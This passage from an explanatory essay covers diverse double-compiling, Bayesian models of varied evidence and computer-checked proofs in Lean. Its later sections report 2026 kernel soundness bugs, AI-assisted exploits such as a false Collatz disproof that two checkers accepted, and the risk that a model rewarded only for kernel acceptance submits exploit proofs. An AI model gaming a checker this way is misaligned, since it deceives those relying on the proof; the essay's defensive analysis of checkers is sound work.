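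Another method doesn't require a value for C. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is too, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the chance of both failing is below 1 in 100 million. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to at most a 15% chance that this bound is wrong, whether or not the doubts are independent.

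A tester might apply the idea to DDC by choosing a verified compiler such as CompCert for the second test. Suppose that, without a common cause, the chance that CompCert or its tools would hide the corruption is only 1%, instead of 4.04%. With c still at 1%, m after two passes would be:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404 × 0.01 ≈ 1.04%

An ordinary second compiler gave 1.16%, so the proof would make little difference unless the tester also reduced c.

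The argument that makes multiplication safe for the reactor doesn't apply to DDC either. It relies on averaging over many occasions when system A might fail, while DDC has only one input that matters, sP. An attacker who has corrupted CompCert's executable has probably corrupted the other trusted compiler too. CompCert's proof doesn't cover such an attack, so the tester has to include the risk in c.

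## When more agreement adds little or counts against the result

Testers who change the compiler, the operating system or the processor between tests are following the common advice to get evidence from varied sources. Philosophers of science call the idea behind this advice the variety-of-evidence thesis: if each piece of evidence is equally strong by itself, varied evidence confirms a claim more strongly than less varied evidence. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, notes that philosophers once called the thesis a "truism of scientific methodology". Since 2002, several philosophers have shown that it is sometimes false, and that whether it holds depends largely on how an unreliable source behaves.

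### When an unreliable instrument answers at random

The first of these results came from Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, an instrument reports "yes" or "no" on whether a claim is true, and the investigator doesn't know whether the instrument is reliable. A reliable instrument is always right. An unreliable one gives a random answer that has nothing to do with the facts. The model needs two numbers:

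- r is the chance that the instrument is reliable.
- α is the chance that an unreliable instrument reports "yes".

The full model also covers instruments that measure a consequence of the claim instead of the claim itself. The version here assumes that this consequence holds exactly when the claim is true.

Suppose the investigator gets two "yes" reports. The inverse likelihood ratio, L, is the probability of those reports if the claim is false divided by their probability if it is true, so a smaller L means stronger evidence. The DDC calculations started from the claim that the compiler is corrupt, so the number they used is the same as L for the opposite claim, that the compiler is clean.

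If both reports come from one instrument and the claim is true, there are two ways to get them. The instrument may be reliable, which has probability r, or it may be unreliable and happen to report "yes" twice, which has probability α²(1 − r). If the claim is false, only an unreliable instrument can report "yes". So:

L (one instrument used twice) = α²(1 − r) / [r + α²(1 − r)]

With two separate instruments, each reports "yes" with probability r + α(1 − r) if the claim is true and α(1 − r) if it is false. The instruments are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

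L (two instruments) = [α(1 − r) / (r + α(1 − r))]²

If r is 0.3 and α is 0.2, L is 0.085 for one instrument used twice and 0.101 for two instruments. Using the same instrument twice is therefore slightly better. It raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 92.1%, compared with 90.8% for two instruments.

Counting cases shows why. Out of 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones, these would get two "yes" reports:

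| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| One instrument used twice | 328 | 28 |
| Two instruments | 194 | 20 |

Using two instruments removes 8 of the 28 misleading results, but it also loses 134 of the 328 correct ones, because a reliable instrument is often paired with an unreliable one that reports "no". A single instrument that is reliable the first time is also reliable the second time.

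Repeating the test also gives evidence about the instrument. In this example, the chance that it is reliable rises from 30% to 52% after one "yes" and to 84% after two, because an unreliable instrument would report "yes" twice in a row only 4% of the time.

Bovens and Hartmann show that one instrument is better than two whenever (1 − α)(1 − r) is more than one half. This can happen only if the instrument is probably unreliable and an unreliable instrument usually reports "no".

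### When an unreliable instrument is stuck on one answer

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science rarely behave like this. Suppose an economist calculates a correlation with statistical software, then runs the same command on the same data again. The answer will be the same even if the data have nothing to do with the economist's claim. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable calculation would eventually give a different answer.

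His other example is OPERA, an experiment that in 2011 appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected a hidden fault, and running the same equipment again would have reproduced it. A second experiment, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so it could give a different result if the fault was in OPERA's detector, which turned out to be the official explanation.

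In Claveau's model, an unreliable instrument is stuck on "yes" with probability α and stuck on "no" otherwise. After one "yes", L is α(1 − r) / (r + α(1 − r)), as in the random model. A second "yes" from the same instrument is then certain, whether or not the claim is true, so it adds nothing. A "yes" from a second, independent instrument squares L.

The two models compare as follows, again with r = 0.3 and α = 0.2. Each percentage is the updated probability of a claim that started at 50%.

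| Evidence | L if unreliable instruments are random | L if they have a fixed bias |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes" | 0.318 (76%) | 0.318 (76%) |
| Two from the same instrument | 0.085 (92%) | 0.318 (76%) |
| One from each of two instruments | 0.101 (91%) | 0.101 (91%) |

If r is above zero, L is below 1, so squaring L makes it smaller. A second independent instrument is therefore always better than repeating the first when bias is fixed.

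### Which model fits a subverted compiler

A subverted compiler is much closer to Claveau's model. If sP, the parent compiler's source code, activates a trigger in the trusted compiler, it will do so every time the tester runs the test. Ten passes with the same tools therefore provide about as much evidence as one. An attacker has little reason to make the hidden code act at random, because a single run in which it did nothing would produce a mismatch. Repetition can still reveal accidents, such as a memory error that spoiled one compilation, but those are very unlikely to cause a false match.

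The trigger could depend on something that varies, such as the date. Running the test with the clock set to 1995 might reveal it, but the tester would be changing the environment as well as repeating the test.

Claveau's model doesn't fit perfectly, because its unreliable instruments give the same answer whether the claim is true or false. A comparison tool that always reports a match behaves this way. But a trusted compiler with the same back door as the compiler under test would give the wrong answer either way, passing the corrupt compiler and failing a clean one. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, mention a 2011 model by Olsson that includes sources that always give the wrong answer. Repeating a test is no more useful with these sources than with Claveau's instruments, because the second answer must still be the same as the first.

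Both models also assume that an instrument's reliability is independent of whether the claim is true. In the running example the two are related, because the trusted compiler is more likely to carry the back door if the compiler under test is corrupt. This dependence doesn't make repetition more useful either.

### Testing a different consequence

Investigators can also vary what they measure. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, keep the fixed-bias model but use consequences that the claim makes more likely but doesn't guarantee. Climate change, for instance, makes a warm year more likely in both the Canadian Prairies and Eastern Europe. Let p be the chance that a consequence holds if the claim is true, and q the smaller chance that it holds if the claim is false.

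They prove three propositions about two "yes" reports:

1. Changing both the instrument and the consequence always gives stronger evidence than changing neither.
2. Changing the instrument always gives stronger evidence than keeping it, whether or not the consequence changes too.
3. Changing the consequence sometimes gives weaker evidence than testing the same one again.

With one instrument, a new consequence is better only if:

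rpq + α(1 − r)(p + q − 1) > 0

With two instruments, the condition is:

[r² + 2rα(1 − r)]pq + [α(1 − r)]²(p + q − 1) > 0

Either condition can fail only if p + q is less than 1, meaning that a true claim often lacks the consequence and a false claim seldom has it.

In one of their examples, an instrument has a 75% chance of being reliable, α = 0.33, p = 0.33 and q = 0.01, and the claim starts with a probability of 50%. A first "yes" raises that probability to 79%. A second "yes" from the same instrument on the same consequence leaves it at 79%. If the second "yes" is instead on a different consequence, the probability falls to 67%, even though the new report supports the claim.

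Again, it helps to count the "yes" reports for 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones:

| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" on one consequence | 330 | 90 |
| "Yes" on two different consequences | 164 | 83 |

About 83 cases in every cell come from instruments stuck on "yes". A true claim seldom has both consequences, so requiring a second "yes" removes half the true claims but hardly any of the false ones. The chance that the instrument is stuck on "yes" rises from 8% to 39% after the first "yes" and to 67% after the second.

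The instrument in this example is probably reliable, which rules out a possible defence of the thesis. Claveau had earlier found exceptions only for sources at least 82% likely to be unreliable, and had suggested that the thesis might assume better sources. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is a useful rule of thumb but not a general law.

The second proposition supports Wheeler's advice to repeat DDC with a different trusted compiler. The third is a reason to be cautious with very strict tests. The stricter detector pen passed 50% of genuine notes and 1% of forgeries, so p + q was only 0.51. DDC is much safer in this respect if mismatches never have innocent causes, because every clean compiler then passes and p is 1.

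### Sources that share only some weaknesses

Most pairs of sources, including OPERA and ICARUS, are only partly independent. In a 2013 paper, Claveau measured independence on a scale from 0, for fully shared reliability, to 1, for full independence. He found that a little more independence could weaken the evidence, but only if each source had less than an 18% chance of being reliable.

Landes found that this measure sometimes produces negative probabilities. For example, if r is 2.5%, α is 90% and the degree of independence is 0.2, the probability that the first source is reliable and the second is stuck on "yes" comes out as −0.03%. Claveau and Grenier used the same method for partly independent sources, so their results for those sources are also in doubt. Their three propositions don't depend on the method, because they compare only fully dependent sources with fully independent ones.

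Landes proposed a simpler measure, λ, which mixes the two extremes:

P = (1 − λ) × P(if fully shared) + λ × P(if independent)

Here P is the probability of any combination of states, such as both sources being stuck on "yes". With this measure, Claveau's exceptions disappear, and more independence always gives stronger evidence in his model.

The same mixture works for masking probabilities. In the running example, two passes have a combined m of 5% if the tests share everything and 0.25% if they are independent. The 1% common cause gave 1.16%, so:

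1.16% = (1 − λ) × 5% + λ × 0.25%

This makes λ about 0.81, which is most of the way to independence, but the tests' combined m is still more than four times what it would be if they were fully independent.

### When reliable instruments make mistakes too

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, reliable instruments are never wrong, and in Claveau's, biased instruments always give the same answer. In medicine, a good trial can reach the wrong result by chance, and a trial that a drug company pays for can still find that the drug doesn't work. Osimani and Landes's *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) therefore uses a model in which reliable sources make random errors. Biased sources in this model don't always report "yes", but they do so more often than reliable ones, whether or not the claim is true.

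In this model, repeating a test with the same source is better than using a second source only if biased sources have a lower ratio of false-positive rate to true-positive rate than unbiased sources. The probability that a source is biased doesn't affect which option is better.

Suppose an unbiased trial has a 5% false-positive rate and detects 80% of real effects. The ratio of these rates is 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25%. If a biased trial detects every real effect, repetition is better only if the biased trial's false-positive rate is below 6.25%. (The summary by Osimani and Landes gives 21% for this example, but that figure comes from mixing up the error rates.) The model's definition of bias also requires the rate to be above 5%, so the exception covers only trials with a very slight bias. If the biased trial gave a false positive half the time, a second source would clearly be better.

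They conclude that the thesis holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased. Shared subversion is an extreme case of this bias, because the trusted compiler then passes the corrupt compiler every time.

*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* also points out that, oddly, a run of "yes" reports from one instrument never looks too good to be true in Bovens and Hartmann's model, however long it is. The model assumes that unreliable instruments answer at random and reliable ones are perfect, so a long run can only indicate that the instrument is reliable.

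### Too many witnesses

Unanimous agreement can be suspicious in other settings, such as police line-ups, as *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows. Its figures come from experiments in which people watched a staged crime and then tried to pick out the culprit. Witnesses chose a guilty suspect 52% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% still chose somebody, so an innocent suspect in a line-up of six had about a 13% chance of being picked.

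They then assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, the model gives:

| Witnesses, all of whom pick the suspect | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 13 | 52% |

Confidence that the suspect is guilty peaks when three witnesses agree and never reaches 95%. In a fair line-up, ten witnesses in a row would pick a guilty suspect only 0.14% of the time, because nearly half of witnesses fail to recognise the culprit. In a biased line-up, they would pick the suspect 35% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Biased line-ups are rare, but after ten identifications in a row, bias is the more likely explanation. Even if only 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence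 peaks at five witnesses, and ten identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

These figures depend on the assumption that a line-up is either fair for every witness or badly biased for every witness. The police might run the procedure properly for some witnesses and not others, and many line-ups may be only slightly biased. Gunn and colleagues chose the simple model because they lacked data for a more detailed one.

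They also apply it to a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges voted to convict. In their model this rule makes statistical sense. The Talmud instead bases the rule on the requirement that the court put off sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

### A test that every prime number passes

Another example from Gunn and colleagues is closer to DDC. Encryption software often has to check that a very large number is prime, and a common method is the Rabin–Miller test. A prime passes every round, while any other number has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing each one, so the chance of wrongly accepting a number after k rounds is at most 4⁻ᵏ. After 64 rounds, it is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, a common target.

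This calculation trusts the computer. A stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in its memory, and the wrong flip could make the program accept everything. Gunn and colleagues compiled a simpler prime-checking program with GCC and found that the instructions for returning 0 and 1 differed by a single bit. They assumed that the Rabin–Miller program has at least one such bit too. Using Google's data on memory errors, they estimated that the chance of that bit having flipped after a month in memory is f = 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. The chance of a wrong acceptance is then:

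4⁻ᵏ(1 − f) + f

The common-cause formula applies here too, with f as the common-cause term, so no number of rounds can bring the risk below f. After about 21 rounds, a flipped bit is the more likely cause of a wrong acceptance. After 64 rounds, the true risk is more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk calculated from the algorithm alone. Memory that detects and corrects errors removes most of the risk from flipped bits.

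Unlike more agreement in the line-up, more passes never weaken the evidence from the prime test, because a prime number should pass a hundred times in a row.

### Why a run of exact matches is not suspicious

An extra pass can't lower confidence if true claims always pass. Unanimous agreement is therefore suspicious only if a hidden fault could produce it and an honest process would often produce disagreement. Witnesses at line-ups often disagree, but Wheeler's Proof 2 shows that a clean compiler always matches in DDC under normal conditions, so unanimous matches there are not suspicious.

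Innocent mismatches can change this. In an invented example, a tester runs DDC with several trusted compilers, each with an m of 5%, and their failures are independent. There is also a 2% chance that the comparison script has a bug and reports a match whatever the files contain. The prior chance of corruption is 1%, as before. Now compare a test with no innocent mismatches to one in which leftover bytes and similar problems spoil half of the matches, at random:

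| Tests run, all of which pass | Chance of corruption with no innocent mismatches | Chance of corruption if half the matches are spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 3 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 710 |
| 5 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 250 |
| 10 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 105 |

If a clean compiler always matches, the evidence levels off with more passes, as it does for the prime test. If a clean compiler sometimes fails to match, the evidence is strongest after two passes and has almost disappeared by the tenth. A clean compiler would then match ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, while the script has a 1 in 50 chance of being broken, so ten straight matches are more likely to come from a broken script.

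The earlier conclusion that oversensitivity does no harm therefore applies to a single pass whose comparison works. If a tester expects many innocent mismatches and gets none, the comparison needs checking. The table also assumes that the tester counts every test. If the tester ran twenty tests and counted only the ten that matched, those matches would not be surprising, and the ten omitted results would show that the script can report a mismatch.

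The tester can deal with the problem by removing the causes of innocent mismatches, as Wheeler did for tcc, or by testing the script directly. Bovens and Hartmann discuss calibration, which means trying an instrument on cases with known answers, such as a dating method on artefacts with carved dates. In their model, the investigator checks that the instrument reports "yes" when the answer is known to be "yes". That would expose an instrument that answers at random, but one stuck on "yes" would pass, so a DDC tester needs a case where the right answer is "no".

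A simple way to test the comparison script is to copy stage2, change a random byte and compare the copy with the original. This takes seconds, and a script that always reports a match will fail. Testing the trusted compiler for shared subversion in the same way would be much harder, because the tester would need a compiler already known to contain the attacker's back door.

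## A second case: mathematical proofs checked by computer

Unlike DDC testers, people who check mathematical proofs by computer have real failures to learn from. Researchers have found faults in the checking programs, written false proofs that exploit them, and recorded which other programs accepted those proofs.

The verification test here asks whether a proof establishes a particular formal statement. Its main trusted component is a small program called a kernel.

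### A large program that searches and a small one that checks

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Another is Rocq, formerly called Coq.

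In Lean, a statement is a type, like "whole number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that receives a pair (a, b), in which a proves A and b proves B, and returns (b, a). The kernel works out the type of the result. Since b proves B and a proves A, the new pair proves "B and A", as the statement requires. If the function returned (a, b), the types wouldn't match and the kernel would reject the proof.

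Few people write such objects by hand. A user or an AI model writes short commands, and a large part of Lean called the elaborator turns them into a complete proof object. None of this software has to be correct, because the kernel checks the finished object regardless of how it was made. DDC has the same advantage, because it doesn't matter who made a compiler if it matches stage2.

The trusted base consists of the kernel, the compiler that built it, the libraries that handle its memory and large numbers, the operating system and the processor. Every proof also relies on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list also shows any use of `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, uses only three standard axioms.

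### Three programs for Wheeler's proofs

Wheeler divided the work on his own DDC proofs in a similar way. The program prover9 searched for each proof, a second program, ivy, rechecked the steps, and a third, mace4, tested whether the assumptions were consistent.

The third check matters because in most systems of logic, contradictory assumptions can prove anything. If Wheeler's assumptions had contradicted each other, prover9 could have "proved" that every compiler is clean, and the proof would have passed ivy's check because each step would have been valid. Mace4 tries to build a model, an imaginary situation in which all the assumptions are true at once. If it succeeds, the assumptions can't contradict each other. In *Success on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) advises anyone who uses such tools to run this check too.

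One of the proofs has 30 steps, so people can still read it. A colleague, Reg Meeson, spent many hours reviewing the proofs. None of the three programs can check whether the assumptions describe real compilers, which the dissertation treats as a separate question.

### What an accepted proof leaves open

The same gap exists in Lean. If Lean's trusted base works, an accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

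*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. The faulty version allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Lean accepts the faulty version as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it, so the mistake would probably be noticed.

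A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately introduced one into a Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the target with the requirement that subtracting the target from their sum gives 0. Since 6 − 20 counts as 0, the primes 3 and 3 meet this requirement for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks accepted the proof, which was valid for the altered statement.

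Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the theorem readers care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem.

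An accepted proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't follow the written argument. The Lean proof still establishes the formal theorem, but it isn't evidence that every step of the written argument is right.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. This rules out a translation method that always works, but it doesn't prevent a mathematician from reading a particular formal statement and deciding whether it is the right one.

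### Known faults in kernels

A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. A single proof of a contradiction makes every statement provable. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs, which grows by about one a year. Mario Carneiro wrote a second checker for Lean, called lean4lean, and began proving it correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already uncovered one soundness bug.

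In the summer of 2026, people began finding kernel bugs in Lean much faster. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days after the fix came out, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

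The proof was false, but the kernel accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem to the way Lean handles data types defined in terms of themselves, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel generates a simpler definition of such a type to work with. If the contents of the type didn't mention one of its parameters, the kernel dropped that parameter from the simpler definition before checking it, so a proof could put something invalid there without being rejected. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

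Other faults lay outside the kernel's logic. In its notes for version 4.33.1, Lean (2026) describes a 32-bit counter that tracks how many parts of a program are using an object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow, corrupt the kernel's memory and prove a contradiction. Old versions of GMP, a library for calculating with large numbers, could also cause wrong results.

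A false proof can pass without a fault in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits an error in a function that cuts up text. The proof relies on running compiled code instead of having the kernel check the calculation. Listing the proof's axioms helps expose this, because Lean records the reliance on compiled code as an additional axiom.

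### What independent checkers add

Anyone can save a Lean proof object and check it with another kernel. The main external kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. But Kumar's disproof passed nanoda's check as well.

Five days after Kumar published it, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing huge proof objects for a second checker to towing a spare car that then breaks down too. He prefers a design by Robin Milner, in which the programming language allows only the kernel's rules of inference to create a theorem, so nobody has to store the proof.

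Evidence against his doubts about second checkers arrived almost immediately. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in security to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, nanoda caught all the mistakes found by 1 August. Researchers had gone looking for these bugs, which were not errors in proofs that anyone relied on, but they show that a second checker can catch what the first one misses.

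The results for four of the faults show how much depends on the particular checker:

| Fault in Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter | Doesn't have this bug, but an old version accepted Kumar's proof because of another | Has the same bug |
| Faulty check of whether an expression is a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Probably doesn't have it |
| Stored comparisons that made answers depend on the order of earlier ones | Rejected both known exploits | Unknown |
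| Overflowing memory counter | Unaffected | Uses the same Lean runtime |

Lean4lean had the first bug because Carneiro copied that part of its design from the official kernel. Nanoda had the bug in the second row even though a different programmer wrote it in a different language. Perhaps nanoda and the official kernel followed the same design there too.

All the checkers share Lean's underlying theory. Hales describes a reassuring result by Benjamin Werner, who showed in 1997 how to translate between a similar theory and standard set theory with some additional axioms. If that set theory contained a contradiction, even a perfect kernel could accept a false theorem. External checkers also depend on the program that exports the proof from Lean. If that program exported the wrong statement, they would all check the wrong one.

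In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. Joachim Breitner, of the organisation that develops Lean, closely supervised the work. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's text, but it assumes that set theory is consistent, and it was checked by Lean's official kernel. A user who relies on con-leche to catch faults in the official kernel is therefore partly relying on that kernel. Checking con-leche's proof with nanoda would reduce this dependence.

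Con-leche's proof doesn't cover the Lean compiler and runtime that turn it into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. De Moura's argument for running both versions is that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both Lean's compiler and Rust's, which resembles the argument for DDC.

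### A search for anything the kernel accepts

People who formalise a proof by hand usually want to understand why the theorem is true. Their mistakes are mostly gaps and wrong steps, which a kernel easily rejects, and they have little reason to use the unusual parts of Lean where soundness bugs are likely. Before 2026, a fault could therefore remain in a kernel for a long time without affecting any real proof.

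If an AI model has to keep trying until the kernel accepts something, and acceptance is the only measure of success, a proof that exploits a bug counts as much as a real one and may be much easier to find. The model can find such a proof without intending to cheat. Suppose each invalid proof it submits has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting an exploitable fault. A million independent attempts would then have a 63% chance of hitting at least one.

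A capable model can also look for faults directly. After Selsam reported the bug in the stored comparisons, an OpenAI agent produced two different exploits for it. De Moura said of the Collatz case that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted on the security mailing list Openwall, 2026).

Kumar's disproof is especially worrying because it combined two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to inspect an expression, and nanoda inspected the same expression but wrongly accepted it. The nanoda bug had become public, with a fix, only a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that models had simply become good enough to find such bugs.

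Lean's developers have responded by isolating the kernel and adding checkers. Many of the exploits used metaprogramming, a feature that lets a user's code send definitions straight to the kernel. Some people proposed restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura objected that an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself, in a separate process.

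A tool called comparator does much of this. The user supplies a reference file with the intended statement. Comparator runs the submitted code in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the machine. It then exports the proof and checks the statement, the axioms and every inference. This protects against code that interferes with a kernel running in the same process, but not against every kernel bug. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 list two soundness bugs that could still affect comparator users who didn't run an external checker (Lean, 2026). The online version now runs the external checker nanoda by default, and its operators follow nanoda's updates daily.

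The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all the additional kernels, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupt. The official kernel now rechecks some of the rules it generates and, by default, rejects numbers that would take up more than 128 MB.

These checks are hardest to run on the largest proofs, which need them most. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took around 20 person-years and about 500,000 lines. AI-written proofs now exceed 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current method of running external kernels won't scale to the largest projects people are proposing.

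### Checking Fermat's Last Theorem

Claude wrote its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. The work took eleven days and produced about 13 million lines. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. Dozens of agents proved 29,511 theorems on a platform that compiled each proof separately and treated the statements that proof relied on as true.

That arrangement could have concealed a gap between the pieces. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the team checked the whole proof afterwards:

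1. The morning after the last piece was finished, they recompiled every theorem from source outside the platform.
2. The next day they built everything as a single Lean project. The build would have failed if the final theorem had used `sorry` or any axioms other than the standard three. It also derived Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from theirs.
3. They ran comparator, which confirmed that the statement matched a reference file relying only on Mathlib, and put the entire proof through Lean's kernel again.
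4. They ran nanoda, with small published changes to make it faster, and it accepted every definition and theorem.

The third step makes it unnecessary to review the thousands of intermediate definitions. A strange definition might make the proof harder to understand, but it couldn't change the meaning of a final statement that doesn't mention it.

Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, also compiled the code, which required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he asked an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent returned about 100 lines, which he read, and they only defined a shortcut for writing proofs. This check was well chosen because most of the exploits found that summer needed metaprogramming, which would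 have had to appear in lines like these. He also saw that the code steadily developed the mathematics the theorem requires, which a proof based on a kernel bug would not need to do.

### Checking the classification of finite simple groups

In October, Axiom Math completed a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Finite groups are mathematical descriptions of symmetry, and the simple ones are the building blocks of all the others. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. Lean's kernel checked every step.

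In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues also report finding an issue in a published argument for an important result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They proved the theorem by another route.

The statement is much harder to check than Fermat's. It says that every finite simple group belongs to one of three infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. To understand it in full, a mathematician has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions spread across an AI-written library. As of November, Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

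He thinks the strongest evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom proved the theorem. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list. The theorem as stated would then be false, and the proof should have failed. A definition that was too broad could still pass this check, because adding extra groups to the list makes the theorem easier to prove. A reviewer with limited time should therefore look first for definitions that include too much.

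### How the masking probability compares with that for compilers

For a proof, m is the chance that the whole check accepts it even though it doesn't establish the intended theorem. Data on the official kernel and nanoda cover one part of this. De Moura's postmortem and Lean's release notes report whether nanoda shared ten of the programming mistakes found in July and August 2026, and it shared only one. This suggests nanoda might accept about 10% of the false proofs that get past the official kernel by accident.

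The figure is very rough, since it comes from a few mistakes that people happened to find, not all of which could produce a false theorem. It also doesn't apply to a proof designed to pass both kernels, because an author who knows of a shared bug, or of one bug in each kernel, can get past both nearly every time. As with compilers, m depends mainly on who is trying to pass the test.

Proof checking is weaker than DDC in one respect. A kernel outputs only yes or no, so two kernels with completely different bugs can give the same wrong answer, as they did for Kumar. In DDC, unrelated back doors would cause a mismatch. The attacker's job is also easier in proof checking, because an attacker can use a false proof to exploit faults already in the kernels and doesn't have to break into a supplier and corrupt the checker beforehand.

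On the other hand, anyone can recheck a proof later with a better kernel, and an exploit stops working once somebody fixes the bug. But the update has to reach every checker. In its notes on the Collatz bug, Lean (2026) urges people who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

The prior matters as much here as it does for compilers. In an invented example, an AI search has a 50% chance of producing an accepted proof if a statement is true, and a 1% chance of producing an accepted exploit if it is false. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that the statement is false by 0.01 / 0.50, or 0.02:

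| Chance that the statement is false | Before the check | After one kernel accepts | After a second accepts, if it catches 90% of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem that experts already accept | 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Surprising disproof of a famous conjecture | 99% | 66% | 17% |

If the exploit was designed for both kernels, the second acceptance adds no evidence, and the last column is the same as the one before it. So people were right to suspect the Collatz disproof even after two checkers had accepted it.

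The example assumes that the formal statement is the intended one. A wrong statement is a common cause of failure for every kernel, like a corrupt operating system shared by every run of DDC. A few people can make this risk very small by reading the statement if it is one line long, like Fermat's. If it depends on thousands of lines of unreviewed definitions, reading those definitions will probably reduce m more than running a seventh kernel.

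## Reporting the result and deciding whether it is strong enough

Someone who reads that a compiler passed DDC, or that several kernels accepted a proof, still has to decide whether to rely on that compiler or proof. Wheeler compared passing DDC to a legal proof, and courts routinely act on evidence that falls short of certainty.

### Standards of proof

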